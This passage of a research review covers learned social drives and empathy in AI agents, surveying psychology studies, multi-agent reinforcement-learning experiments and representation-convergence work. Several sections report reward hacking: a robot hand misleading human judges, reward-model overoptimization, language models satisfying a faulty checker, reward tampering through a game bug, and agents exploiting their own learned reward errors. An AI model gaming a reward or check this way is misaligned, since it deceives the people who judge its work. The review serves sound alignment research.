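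*To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 296 Americans and photographs of mostly neutral faces. As in earlier studies, participants tended to avoid empathizing with single people, but they slightly preferred to empathize with groups. Effort is again a plausible explanation. Participants found describing one person easier than empathizing with them (2.74 against 3.56 on a five-point scale of effort), but describing a group was nearly as hard as empathizing with it (3.30 against 3.46). The group photographs also showed whole bodies and more varied expressions, which may have made feelings easier to guess. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* reports the same avoidance of empathy with strangers in seven more experiments with 1,348 people, and finds that choices also depend on expected benefits such as social reward.

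Two studies of patients with brain damage used the same task. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy people rated sharing feelings as more effortful than describing (3.23 against 2.35), while the difference among 20 people with amygdala damage was small and not significant (2.68 against 2.38). This is an interesting hint because Byrnes puts many of his short-term predictors in the amygdala. However, a difference that is significant in one small group and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* also found that people rated empathy as more effortful, but it found no clear evidence that the damage increased these ratings.

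A stranger's photograph is a mild test of a drive that Byrnes expects to be strongest towards friends and people one admires. Cameron and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did avoid empathy because it would cost them money, take up their time or distress them. In one such study, Cameron, Harris and Payne (2016) concluded that people dehumanize members of stigmatized groups partly because they expect sympathy to exhaust them. This finding is closer to Byrnes's claim because it concerns how people come to see the sufferer, not just which task they prefer.

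### What happens when machines optimize a learned reward

Machines that learn from an imperfect judge give clearer evidence, because researchers can often compare the judgment with the facts. In OpenAI's 2017 work on training simulated robots from human preferences, people watched short clips and chose the better one, and a learned model of their choices supplied the reward. A robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It found this position by trial and error, without understanding that it was misleading people. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

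Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same kind of failure in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of the true judge, and smaller ones learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then optimized text against the imitations and watched both scores. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply generated many answers and kept the one the imitation liked best, the gain in true score followed

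$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger imitations and more training data postponed the decline. For a social drive, this suggests that a fairly good reading may produce real help from a learner that optimizes it weakly and neglect from one that optimizes it hard.

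More recent work suggests that the danger extends beyond early systems. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learned reward can be accurate on average and still train a bad policy, and in Egashira and colleagues' 2026 experiments, language models learned to write whatever a faulty checker would accept. Some roboticists now use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge from camera pictures whether a robot has succeeded. Such a model can recognize far more situations than a reward model trained on a few hundred clips. But if it sees only what the camera shows, a hand in the right place could mislead it just as it misled people in 2017.

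In all of these systems, the judge is separate from the learner. The learner can change the signs the judge relies on or block its view, but it can't direct the judge's attention or gradually train it to disregard failure. An animal can do both, because its drive reads its own world model. The machine results therefore probably understate how many ways a learned social drive can go wrong, although an animal's knowledge of what it has done can also act as a safeguard.

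### What a true-state reward still allows

Under a true-state reward, silencing the partner, leaving, daydreaming and self-deception all leave the penalty unchanged. They may make things worse, because an agent that isn't watching is less likely to find out what would help.

Even when a drive reads the true state correctly, its formula can reward the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. The game counted the hits correctly, but its designers had wanted the boat to win. Similarly, a program that penalizes an agent for the total distress of everyone alive rewards it for killing the person who suffers most. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI moved only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, even though it read their feelings correctly.

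An agent could also attack the program that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A learner that found such a bug could in principle set its own score. In a small grid world with no such bug, the agent's actions can't change the reward function.

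A partner's injury lowers a true-state reward whether or not the agent looks, but an agent whose drive reads learned concepts is hurt by the injury only when it looks, so it can avoid the hurt by turning away. A simulation with a true-state reward can therefore show whether an agent learns to dress a wound, but not how much worry, love or pride it would take to keep an animal from turning away.

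## Experiments that replace the true state with a learned reading

A few researchers have taken the true state out of the reward, at least in part, so the agent has to work out how its partner is doing. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man have come closest to what an animal has to do. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), they still supplied the partner's true energy and left the reading of visible behaviour to future work. A year later, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* repeated those experiments and added a version where the agent learns to read its partner's expression.

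### Coupling an agent's needs to its partner's

Each of their agents has a single need, energy, with an ideal level. The drive $D$ measures how far the agent's energy is from that level, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Coupling adds half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

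A coupled agent therefore gets half as much reward for feeding a hungry partner as it would get for feeding itself when equally hungry.

The first of three simulated worlds imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and either eats it or passes it to a partner, who cannot act. Each agent is either full, with a drive of 0.05, or hungry, with a drive of 3.00. A full agent that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step, so passing food carries a risk. Looking one step ahead, a full possessor loses about 0.29 on average by passing (before multiplying by $\beta$), and gains about 1.47 if the partner is hungry. Any coupling weight above 0.1 would make passing food to a hungry partner worthwhile. Without coupling, passing brings only the loss, so a possessor should always eat.

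In the second world, the partner sits at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other end, so the possessor has to fetch the food, carry it and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with an ideal level of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, and a piece of food adds 0.1. The drive is the square of the energy, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the third world, both agents roam an open field. An agent whose energy is below −0.7 can't move, and rare accidents put a healthy agent in this state. Its partner then has about 300 steps to bring food before the immobile agent dies.

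Yoshida and Man compared agents that only saw their partner's energy ("cognitive empathy"), agents that were coupled to it without seeing it ("affective empathy"), agents with both ("full empathy"), and agents with neither. In all three worlds, agents without coupling did not learn to help, even when they could see that their partner was starving. Agents with coupling did learn to help. In the food-sharing world, coupled agents that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could see it passed food mostly when the partner was hungry.

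The failure of observation alone is understandable. If feeding the partner leaves the agent worse off, seeing the partner's hunger more clearly gives it no reason to help. The partner's death ends the episode, which might have given a selfish agent a reason to keep the partner alive, but the agents didn't learn to do so.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilt the comparison in a small hand-written controller that doesn't learn. The controller plans by predicting its own internal state, and the partner's hunger affects that state only through a coupling of strength $\lambda$. In a one-step choice with energies of 0.55 for the possessor and 0.20 for the partner, the controller switched from eating the food to passing it at $\lambda \approx 0.91$. In a corridor, a coupled controller fetched food and passed it to the partner on step 9 of 18. It didn't do this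 when the coupling was cut or given an incorrect value for the partner's energy. When Sanyal raised the energy costs, no coupling strength up to 1 led to a rescue within the episode. Sanyal also points out that setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the only way the partner's state can affect the plan. The result therefore doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer agent, such as one that expects favours in return.

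### Reading a partner's expression

For the version with a learned reading, Yoshida and Man gave every agent a "face" made of five numbers. A small neural network with random, fixed weights computes these numbers from the agent's energy, and both agents have the same network. The possessor can sense its own energy and its own five numbers, so it can learn to get from one to the other. It trains a second network, the self-decoder, to minimize

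$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\text{dec}(v_{\text{self},n}) - s_{\text{self},n}\big)^2$$

where $v$ is the expression, $s$ is the energy, and $N$ is the number of examples. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and uses the result in place of the partner's energy. If the decoded energy is −0.6, the estimated drive is 0.36 and the coupled agent adds 0.18 to its own drive.

This resembles Byrnes's proposal, in which a predictor learns from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. The decoder never receives the partner's true energy as a training target.

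Yoshida and Man trained each kind of agent 20 times in the row of squares and measured how many steps both agents survived. Agents that observed the partner received either its raw expression or the decoded energy. As a control, some agents kept a decoder with random weights that never learned anything. The table gives the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Decoder and what the agent observes | Observation only | Coupling only | Both |
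|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | (same agents) | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | (same agents) | 1,182 ± 791 |

Agents with only coupling don't observe the partner, so there is one result for each state of the decoder. A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps. The figures for observation alone are close to that, which suggests those agents hardly ever fed their partner.

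A trained decoder clearly helped the agents that had both coupling and observation, by roughly 1,500 steps or more. For agents with coupling only, the gain of about 500 steps is well within the uncertainty. An agent that can't see its partner's expression can still learn to deliver food regularly, which doesn't require a very good reading.

### How an untrained decoder can keep a partner alive

Yoshida and Man were surprised that agents whose decoder had learned nothing still kept their partners alive three to five times as long as agents without coupling did (bottom half of the table). They didn't see this in the food-sharing world, and they suspect that it depends on energy being continuous.

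A simple calculation supports them. The partner's expression depends only on its energy $e$, so even a random decoder turns $e$ into some number $f(e)$, and the coupled drive penalizes $f(e)^2$. Suppose a random decoder computes $f(e) = 0.2 - 0.5e$. When the partner is hungry, at $e = -0.6$, the output is 0.5, which would mean that the partner has eaten too much. But a piece of food raises $e$ to −0.5 and lowers the output to 0.45, so the penalty falls and the agent gets a reward. Feeding keeps earning rewards until the partner's energy is around 0.4, so the partner ends up overfed but alive.

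Another random decoder might compute $f(e) = 0.6 + 0.5e$. Its output reaches zero only at $e = -1.2$, beyond the point of starvation, so every piece of food increases the penalty and the agent learns to let its partner starve. This decoder's output rises and falls with the partner's true energy, while the first decoder's moves in the opposite direction, so a researcher who compared the two by correlation would pick the second, even though it leads the agent to let its partner starve.

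The wide intervals fit this explanation. An interval of ±802 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average of 1,125. Some runs probably went very well and many went badly, depending on the random weights. In the food-sharing world, a partner is either full or hungry, so a wrong reading can't hold it at a level in between.

Helping therefore shows only that helping lowers the agent's reading of its partner, not that the reading is correct. Sanyal's incorrect energy signal eliminated helping, presumably because the signal didn't respond properly when the partner ate.

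The trained decoder works because of several things the program still supplies. Both agents have the same expression network, and it never changes, so whatever the possessor learns about its own face is also true of its partner's. The possessor also sees its own expression in the same five-number form as its partner's, whereas a child can't see its own face. The partner's numbers arrive in a labelled channel at every step, even from the far end of the row, so the possessor never has to find its partner or recognize a face. The partner also can't hide its hunger or pretend to be hungry. If the partner's expression network differed from the possessor's, the trained decoder might do no better than a random one, but Yoshida and Man didn't test that.

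Learning from oneself may have a subtler weakness. An agent that feeds itself well has few examples of its own starving face to learn from. The agent in this experiment presumably starved often enough early in training to provide them. But a person who has lived comfortably may have no examples of their own extreme pain to help them read it in someone else.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner switch from privileged information to a learned estimate, though for a different kind of social drive. Their agents get a reward for affecting what others do. Agent $k$ receives

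$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

on top of its ordinary reward. The first distribution gives agent $j$'s likely next actions after what $k$ has just done, the second gives them averaged over everything $k$ might have done, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. If a neighbour normally turns left half of the time but does so with a probability of 0.9 after the agent's latest move, the agent earns about 0.37.

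In the first version, the program computes these probabilities from the other agents' own policies and rewards the agent even for influencing agents it can't see. In the later version, each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from their previous ones and from its own view. The agent uses this model to estimate what the others would have done if it had acted differently. Because the model is less accurate about agents out of sight, Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only for influence over agents in view.

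They tested both versions in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games that Hughes and colleagues used for their guilty and envious agents. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training:

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples and fines only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from everyone's rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, from the others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
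| Influence, from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

When a learned model replaced the true policies, the result doubled in Cleanup and fell by 45 per cent in Harvest. But the two versions also differed in which agents could influence others. With the true policies, only some of the five agents were influencers (one in the best Cleanup runs and three in the best Harvest runs), and they had to act before the rest. With the learned model, every agent could influence every other. Learning to predict the others also improved performance a little, even without an influence reward. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of the reading error.

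Rewarding an agent for influencing others also does not guarantee that it will help them. In a separate test, one agent was locked in a box. An agent with the influence reward opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, while a selfish agent never did. A freed agent has more behaviour to influence. But an agent can also influence others by frightening them, and Jaques and colleagues accept that their reward might lead to uncooperative influence elsewhere. In Cleanup, however, one influencer helped the others by moving only when it was going after an apple, so they could tell from its movements when there were apples they couldn't see.

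For comparison, they trained agents directly on a mixture of their own and everyone else's rewards. The groups earned more, but the rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, every successful solution left at least one agent without a positive score of its own. With the learned model, agents no longer need privileged access to others' rewards, although the program still supplies a list of the other agents and what each did on the previous step.

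### Inferring what another agent wants

Yoshida and Man's decoder is based on the assumption that the partner's face works like the agent's own. Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN is based on the riskier assumption that the other agent has the same tastes. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) tried to relax the assumption of shared tastes. They give the example of someone who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice, and sees another person happily eating liquorice. The observer can understand this by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

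Their learning agent does something similar with two networks. The first, called the Imagination Network, takes the other agent's situation $s_i$ and turns it into an imagined one, $s_e$. The second is a copy of the learner's own value function, which the program applies to the imagined situation. Training changes the first network so as to minimize

$$L = (1-\delta)\,\text{CE}\big(a_i,\,\pi_{\text{learn}}(a \mid s_e)\big) + \delta\,\lVert s_i - s_e\rVert_1$$

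The first term is small when the learner, in the imagined situation, would do what the other agent actually did ($a_i$). The second keeps the imagined situation close to the real one, and $\delta$ sets the balance. If the other agent walks towards red pellets and the learner likes green ones, the network can satisfy both terms by swapping the colours. The learner then works out the other agent's reward from the imagined values:

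$$\hat R(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. As Senadeera and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of the paper, an agent walking from A to B may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A. Basing the inferred reward on the learner's own values narrows the possibilities, but it also puts the other agent's gains and harms on the learner's scale. This is right only if the two agents care about corresponding things to a similar degree.

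Sympathy, an earlier system by the same group, lacks this anchor and sometimes inferred the wrong rewards. It fits a separate model to the other agent's behaviour and then rescales the inferred rewards as a whole. In one game, the other agent can attack the learner until the learner steps on a button. For a while afterwards, the learner can attack the other agent and earn 10 points. Sympathy failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent, because it assigned such large penalties to taking a step and pressing the button that rescaling made all the other rewards tiny. An agent trained to be considerate using these rewards harmed the other agent about as often as a selfish agent did. In a different game, Sympathy wrongly inferred that opening a door was bad for the other agent, even though there was food for that agent behind the door, and the learner opened it less often.

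EMOTE inferred a strong penalty for being harmed, and the output of its Imagination Network shows roughly how. The game stores the state of the button as 0 when the learner is in danger and 1 when the other agent is. The network learned to turn a 1 into about 0.24 and a 0 into about 0.76, so it represented the other agent's flight as the learner's own flight from danger. Senadeera and colleagues also wrote versions in which a fixed rule made such swaps exactly. These did less harm than the learned version in the games with attacks, but the learned version sometimes did better in the games with doors.

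The learner still gets a lot of help. The program gives it the other agent's view and every action that agent takes, which Senadeera and colleagues compare to robots sharing their sensor data. The other agent has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and both agents have the same possible actions. No agent in these games acts against its own interests or makes a mistake that a learner could take for a preference.

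### Imagining being in the vat

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), Tong, Lu and colleagues avoid guessing the other agent's goal. Their simulation is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent has to reach a goal square, and the shortest way there may lead past vats. The program gives the agent 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.01 per step, and gives no reward for saving anyone.

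While it explores, the agent learns how valuable each situation would be under many random reward functions. Its empathy reward for action $a$ is

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{others}}, \varnothing)\Big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the value under the $i$-th random reward, $s^{\text{others}}$ is the situation from the trapped person's position, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Averaging over random rewards measures how many opportunities a position offers. Suppose, for simplicity, that every square has a random reward between 0 and 1. Somebody stuck on one square gets 0.5 per step on average, while somebody who can reach nine squares can settle on the best, which averages 0.9. Smashing the vat therefore improves the person's prospects whatever they want to do next. Franzmeyer and colleagues reward choice for a similar reason.

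A further term penalizes the agent for reducing its own opportunities, which discourages it from smashing vats needlessly. The rates at which it rescued the trapped person were:

| Layout | Own task only | Task and penalty for damage | Task, penalty and empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's vat on the direct path | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Person's vat off to the side | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped room | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
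| Rescue and detour | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The first row gives another reason not to infer a motive from helpful behaviour. The agent that pursued only its own task rescued the person nearly every time, because the vat was in its way. Tong and colleagues also tried Empathic DQN, which did well when the rescue was near the shortest path and badly when it required a detour.

These results are impressive for an agent that never receives the trapped person's reward, but the world suits the method very well. The agent sees the whole grid, and a separate layer of its input marks the other person, who never moves. Tong and colleagues deliberately made it possible for the agent to fall into a vat too and stay stuck for the rest of the episode, so that its own experience of the misfortune it needs to recognize could serve as a basis for empathy. The reading depends on the person's position and not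 on how they feel, so a child happily hiding in an empty vat would presumably look just as much in need of rescue.

### Keeping a caregiver's values

Children also learn what to care about from other people's approval, and they usually keep caring when nobody is watching. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this with a caregiver who rewards the learner for a while and then leaves. In the basic task, an agent moves around a 5×5 grid with obstacles. Each move forward brings a small penalty, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. When the caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent receives only the movement penalty and soon stops going to the green square.

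The other agent trains a separate network during the caregiver's stay to predict the reward from the situation and the action. Its total reward is

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ comes from the environment, $R_s$ from the caregiver, and $R_i$ from the network's prediction. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With enough training data, the agent performed as well after the caregiver had left as one whose caregiver stayed.

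Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then changed the task. The agent first learned with one obstacle in the grid, then had to keep learning with five, using only its predicted reward. It did better than an agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly differently from one that kept receiving the true reward. Each condition had only ten runs, though, so a modest loss in performance could have gone unnoticed. The agent could improve because recognizing success is easier than planning a route to it, so its reward predictions can still be right in a grid where its old policy fails.

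When the reward network received only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. After the caregiver left, the predicted reward kept rising while the agent reached the green square less and less often. The fault did harm only after the correct reward was gone. This is a small, clear example of an agent exploiting an error in its own learned reading.

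In the most social version, the caregiver rewards the agent when another player reaches the green square. A boulder blocks that player's way, and only the agent can move it. After the caregiver left, the agent kept moving boulders for the other player in grids it hadn't seen before. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver might praise the agent as soon as the boulder is out of the way. The agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, which is another form of the toddler's problem of attachment.

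This learner had correct labels for what it needed to recognize. A human caregiver can praise a child for comforting somebody, but the caregiver also has to judge from outward signs whether the comforting worked. An innate drive to seek approval still has to detect approval, which this learner receives as a number.

### What the programs still supply

All five designs take something away from the programmer's usual supply of information, such as the partner's energy, policy or reward. They leave most of the rest of the path in place, including the decision about which objects count as agents:

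| Design | What the agent now learns | What the program still supplies | Effect on performance | Conditions changed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, 2025 | The partner's energy, from its expression | Identical honest expressions, in view at all times | Coupled agents still learned to help | No |
| Jaques and colleagues | How others will respond | Other agents' identities and latest actions | Better in Cleanup, worse in Harvest | No |
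| Senadeera and colleagues | What another agent wants | Its view and actions; a fixed policy | More harm than with hand-written swaps | No |
| Tong and colleagues | The value of being in the other's position | The whole grid and the other's position | Near-perfect rescue; no comparison with a direct rescue reward | No |
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | When the caregiver would give a reward | Correct rewards during training | No significant loss with enough data; failure with too little | Yes, more obstacles and new grids |

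Several of these studies used more than one layout, but all except Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the agents in every layout they tested. A new maze is also a fairly small change, because the agent only has to recognize a green square again and doesn't have to notice that a smiling friend is unhappy.

Hardly any of the agents could avoid their learned reading by turning away. The possessor receives its partner's expression wherever it stands, and Tong's agent always sees the entire grid. Jaques's agents can lose sight of their neighbours, but their social reward is never negative, so they gain nothing by walking away.

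## When a true-state reward is a fair simplification, and how to test when it is not

Even the partly learned readings in these experiments needed extra networks and convenient assumptions, such as two agents with identical faces. A researcher who wants to study social behaviour could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble and read the partner's distress directly from the program. Several good arguments support this shortcut, though none covers every use of it.

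### What a drive does if it works

A true-state reward lets researchers study what behaviour a drive produces when it works as intended. Suppose agents that dislike inequality ruin their shared orchard. If they had to estimate how many apples the others had, researchers couldn't tell whether the dislike of inequality was a bad drive or the agents had misjudged their neighbours. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the leader's exact action probabilities for this reason.

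Simulations with true-state rewards have produced real findings. McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents shared apples very unevenly even though their reward included everyone's exact earnings, so a more accurate reading of those earnings wouldn't have helped them share more evenly.

Failures under a true-state reward are more informative than successes. The best policy for the true-state reward scores at least as high on it as any policy an agent could learn from a reading with errors. If even the best policy leads to something terrible, the formula of the drive is at fault, and reading errors could hide the fault only by luck. Byrnes's worry that a sympathetic AI would put everyone on heroin drips is an example, and he could raise it without a theory of attachment. A success shows only what the drive does when nothing goes wrong between the partner's condition and the reward.

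A true-state reward is also a fair simplification if the errors in reading that state would be about the same whatever the agent did. It is a poor simplification when the agent can hide the signs of the state, look away from them, or change its own concepts.

### What engineers could use instead of attachment

Another defence applies only to machines. The genome can't point to a learned concept, but a programmer can search the network for one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways to give a brain-like AI concepts of human emotion that its reward function can use.

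The first is to copy the biology. The AI would have humanlike emotions and form concepts of them, and a predictor would learn to recognize those concepts, as in Byrnes's theory of human sympathy. The difficulty is that designers may not be able to leave out the emotions they don't want. Byrnes would like an AI without spite, but an AI that understands people through its own feelings may not recognize spite if it has never felt it. He wonders whether designers would have to include such emotions anyway, at very low levels or only during training.

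The second way is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The AI would watch a lot of video of people and form concepts of their emotions because these help it predict what people do. The programmers would then find and label these concepts. This doesn't obviously require the AI to feel anything, but it runs into the updating dilemma, because the concepts keep changing after the programmers have labelled them.

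The third is to build the concepts by hand. Byrnes thinks most evolutionary psychologists wrongly believe the genome does roughly this, and he guesses that the idea is "kinda incoherent". Listing emotions is easy, but a concept such as grief is useful only because of its connections to things such as funerals, tones of voice and unanswered letters, and the AI has to learn those connections.

Byrnes tentatively favors interpretability. All three would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has, and he thinks producing one might take a complete wiring diagram of a human brain and an enormous amount of interpretation. Labels wouldn't be enough, because the AI also has to use the concepts when it notices a person. The only plan he can think of is to copy humans, with detectors for faces and speech that direct the AI's attention to the person, and probably some reward for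 paying attention.

An engineer therefore has good reason to leave out the biological details of attachment. But any method the engineer uses only estimates how somebody feels, and a capable learner may find where the estimate is wrong. A simulation that uses the true distress fairly represents a machine trained on that estimate only if the engineer's detector stays accurate in the situations the trained machine brings about.

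### Whether capable learners form the same concepts

Labelling would be much easier if all capable learners organized the world in the same way, because an engineer could find the representation of "my partner is in pain" in one network and look in the corresponding place in the next.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures the vision model treated as most similar and the ten captions the language model treated as most similar to its caption, then measured the share that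 matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of observation contains all the information about the underlying events. This is false for other people's feelings, because a face or a voice reveals only some of what a person feels. They accept that learners with different information may agree only as far as their information overlaps.

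Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with more candidates. The overlap between the two kinds of model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 candidates to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Given a picture of a car and many candidates, a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The models form similar broad categories but organize the details differently. If this holds for feelings, two learners might both classify somebody as upset but differ on whether the person is in pain, embarrassed or joking.

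The statistics are in dispute too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that wide networks can look similar by chance, and that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the scores of deeper networks. After they corrected for both, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, though items still had similar close neighbours across networks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that correcting the best match among layers can itself remove the trend. When they compared layers at fixed depths, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found to the stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand.

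Some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity). Similarity that comes from shared design doesn't help with a learner of a different design, such as a brain.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for social drives because it used networks that predict what will happen after an action. Li and colleagues trained predictors of the same design on input from different vision models, in five simulated tasks. The predictors tended to grow more alike during training when their input came from transformers, the kind of network behind most current AI, but stayed different when it came from ResNets,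 an older design. The researchers then used a small trained adapter to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. In a maze, the combined models succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of trials. In a harder task with a wall, success ranged from 0 to 64 per cent, and the two worst results came from combinations that began with the weakest planner.

The best evidence that a label can move between networks is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation between a language model trained only on text and a model that also takes images. They then took the text-only model's direction from "dog" to "elephant", which they had kept out of the fitting, rotated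 it, and added it to the second model's activity for a photograph of a dog. The second model's output then referred to an elephant. Between language models, a rotation had 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best general linear map.

This would help an engineer with a long list of labelled words much more than it would help an innate circuit. After the centring that Murphy and Brostow apply, $m$ labelled words determine the rotation along at most $m-1$ directions. Ten innate cues would therefore determine it along at most nine, while the part of the second model that handles pictures has 1,024 dimensions. Also, "my partner is in pain" is not a single word with its own direction.

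Convergence leaves open a general problem raised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which is that similar internal structure doesn't by itself determine what a representation stands for. Suppose every toddler forms the same concepts of distress, crying, sad faces and her own discomfort, arranged in exactly the same way. An innate drive could still attach to any of the four. Convergence would help someone who already knows which concept is the right one in one learner find it in another.

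### The human example

Humans are the best evidence that attachment can work. Most people come to care about their families and friends, and they keep caring when those people are out of sight. A simulation that assumes a working link is therefore assuming something possible.

In humans, though, the same innate cues may lead to very different moral circles in different cultures. Byrnes gives a speculative historical example in a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He suggests that adults in the Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive until a gradual change in the centuries around 1300–800 BC. People in Mesopotamia fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

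The reward in a typical simulation is computed from the partner's true state, so it is as accurate for a stranger as for a friend and is never triggered by a statue. Adding random noise to the partner's true distress is easy but doesn't reproduce the damaging errors, which are the ones the agent can seek out. Studying those errors requires an agent that estimates distress from its own senses.

### A test that uses the true state for scoring

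A researcher can test whether the shortcut matters for a particular drive by training agents with and without it in the same world. The program still records the partner's true distress, but it bases rewards on that number for only one reference group. For the other agents, it uses the number only to score them. Natural selection works a little like this. Whether an animal's young survive affects which drives it passes on, but the animal never receives that fact as a reward.

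The world needs an agent, a partner with a hidden distress $d_t$ between 0 and 1, and several rooms, so that the agent can lose sight of the partner. All agents have the same senses, the same learning algorithm, and a world model that learns only by predicting what they will sense next. Each pays the cost of its actions and a penalty of $w$ times one of the following numbers:

- **True state:** the partner's distress $d_t$, from the program.
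- **Innate cue:** the output of a cry detector that the researcher fixes before training.
- **Frozen reading:** the output of a predictor that reads the world model. The cry detector trains this predictor for the first fifth of training, and after that it never changes.
- **Updated reading:** the output of the same kind of predictor, which the cry detector goes on training for as long as the agent lives.

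The researcher should choose $w$ separately for each of the four arms, so that an unhelped partner brings the same average penalty in the training world. Otherwise the agents in one arm might help less just because their drive is weaker. A fifth arm, using a predictor with fixed random weights, would be a control, since agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* could keep a partner alive even with an untrained decoder.

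Once the agents help reliably, the researcher copies each of them into five altered worlds:

| Change | Example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| New appearances | Partners have unfamiliar faces but the same cry | The agent doesn't recognize them as partners |
| Silent distress | The agent sees a partner fall, and the partner makes no sound | The agent treats silence as well-being |
| Decoys | Recordings of cries, dolls with sad faces | The agent neglects its partner to look after a doll |
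| An action that hides signs | MUFFLE, or closing a door | The agent silences its partner instead of helping |
| A richer world | Partners start to play-fight, pretend and catch a new illness | The world model reorganizes and the reading stops making sense |

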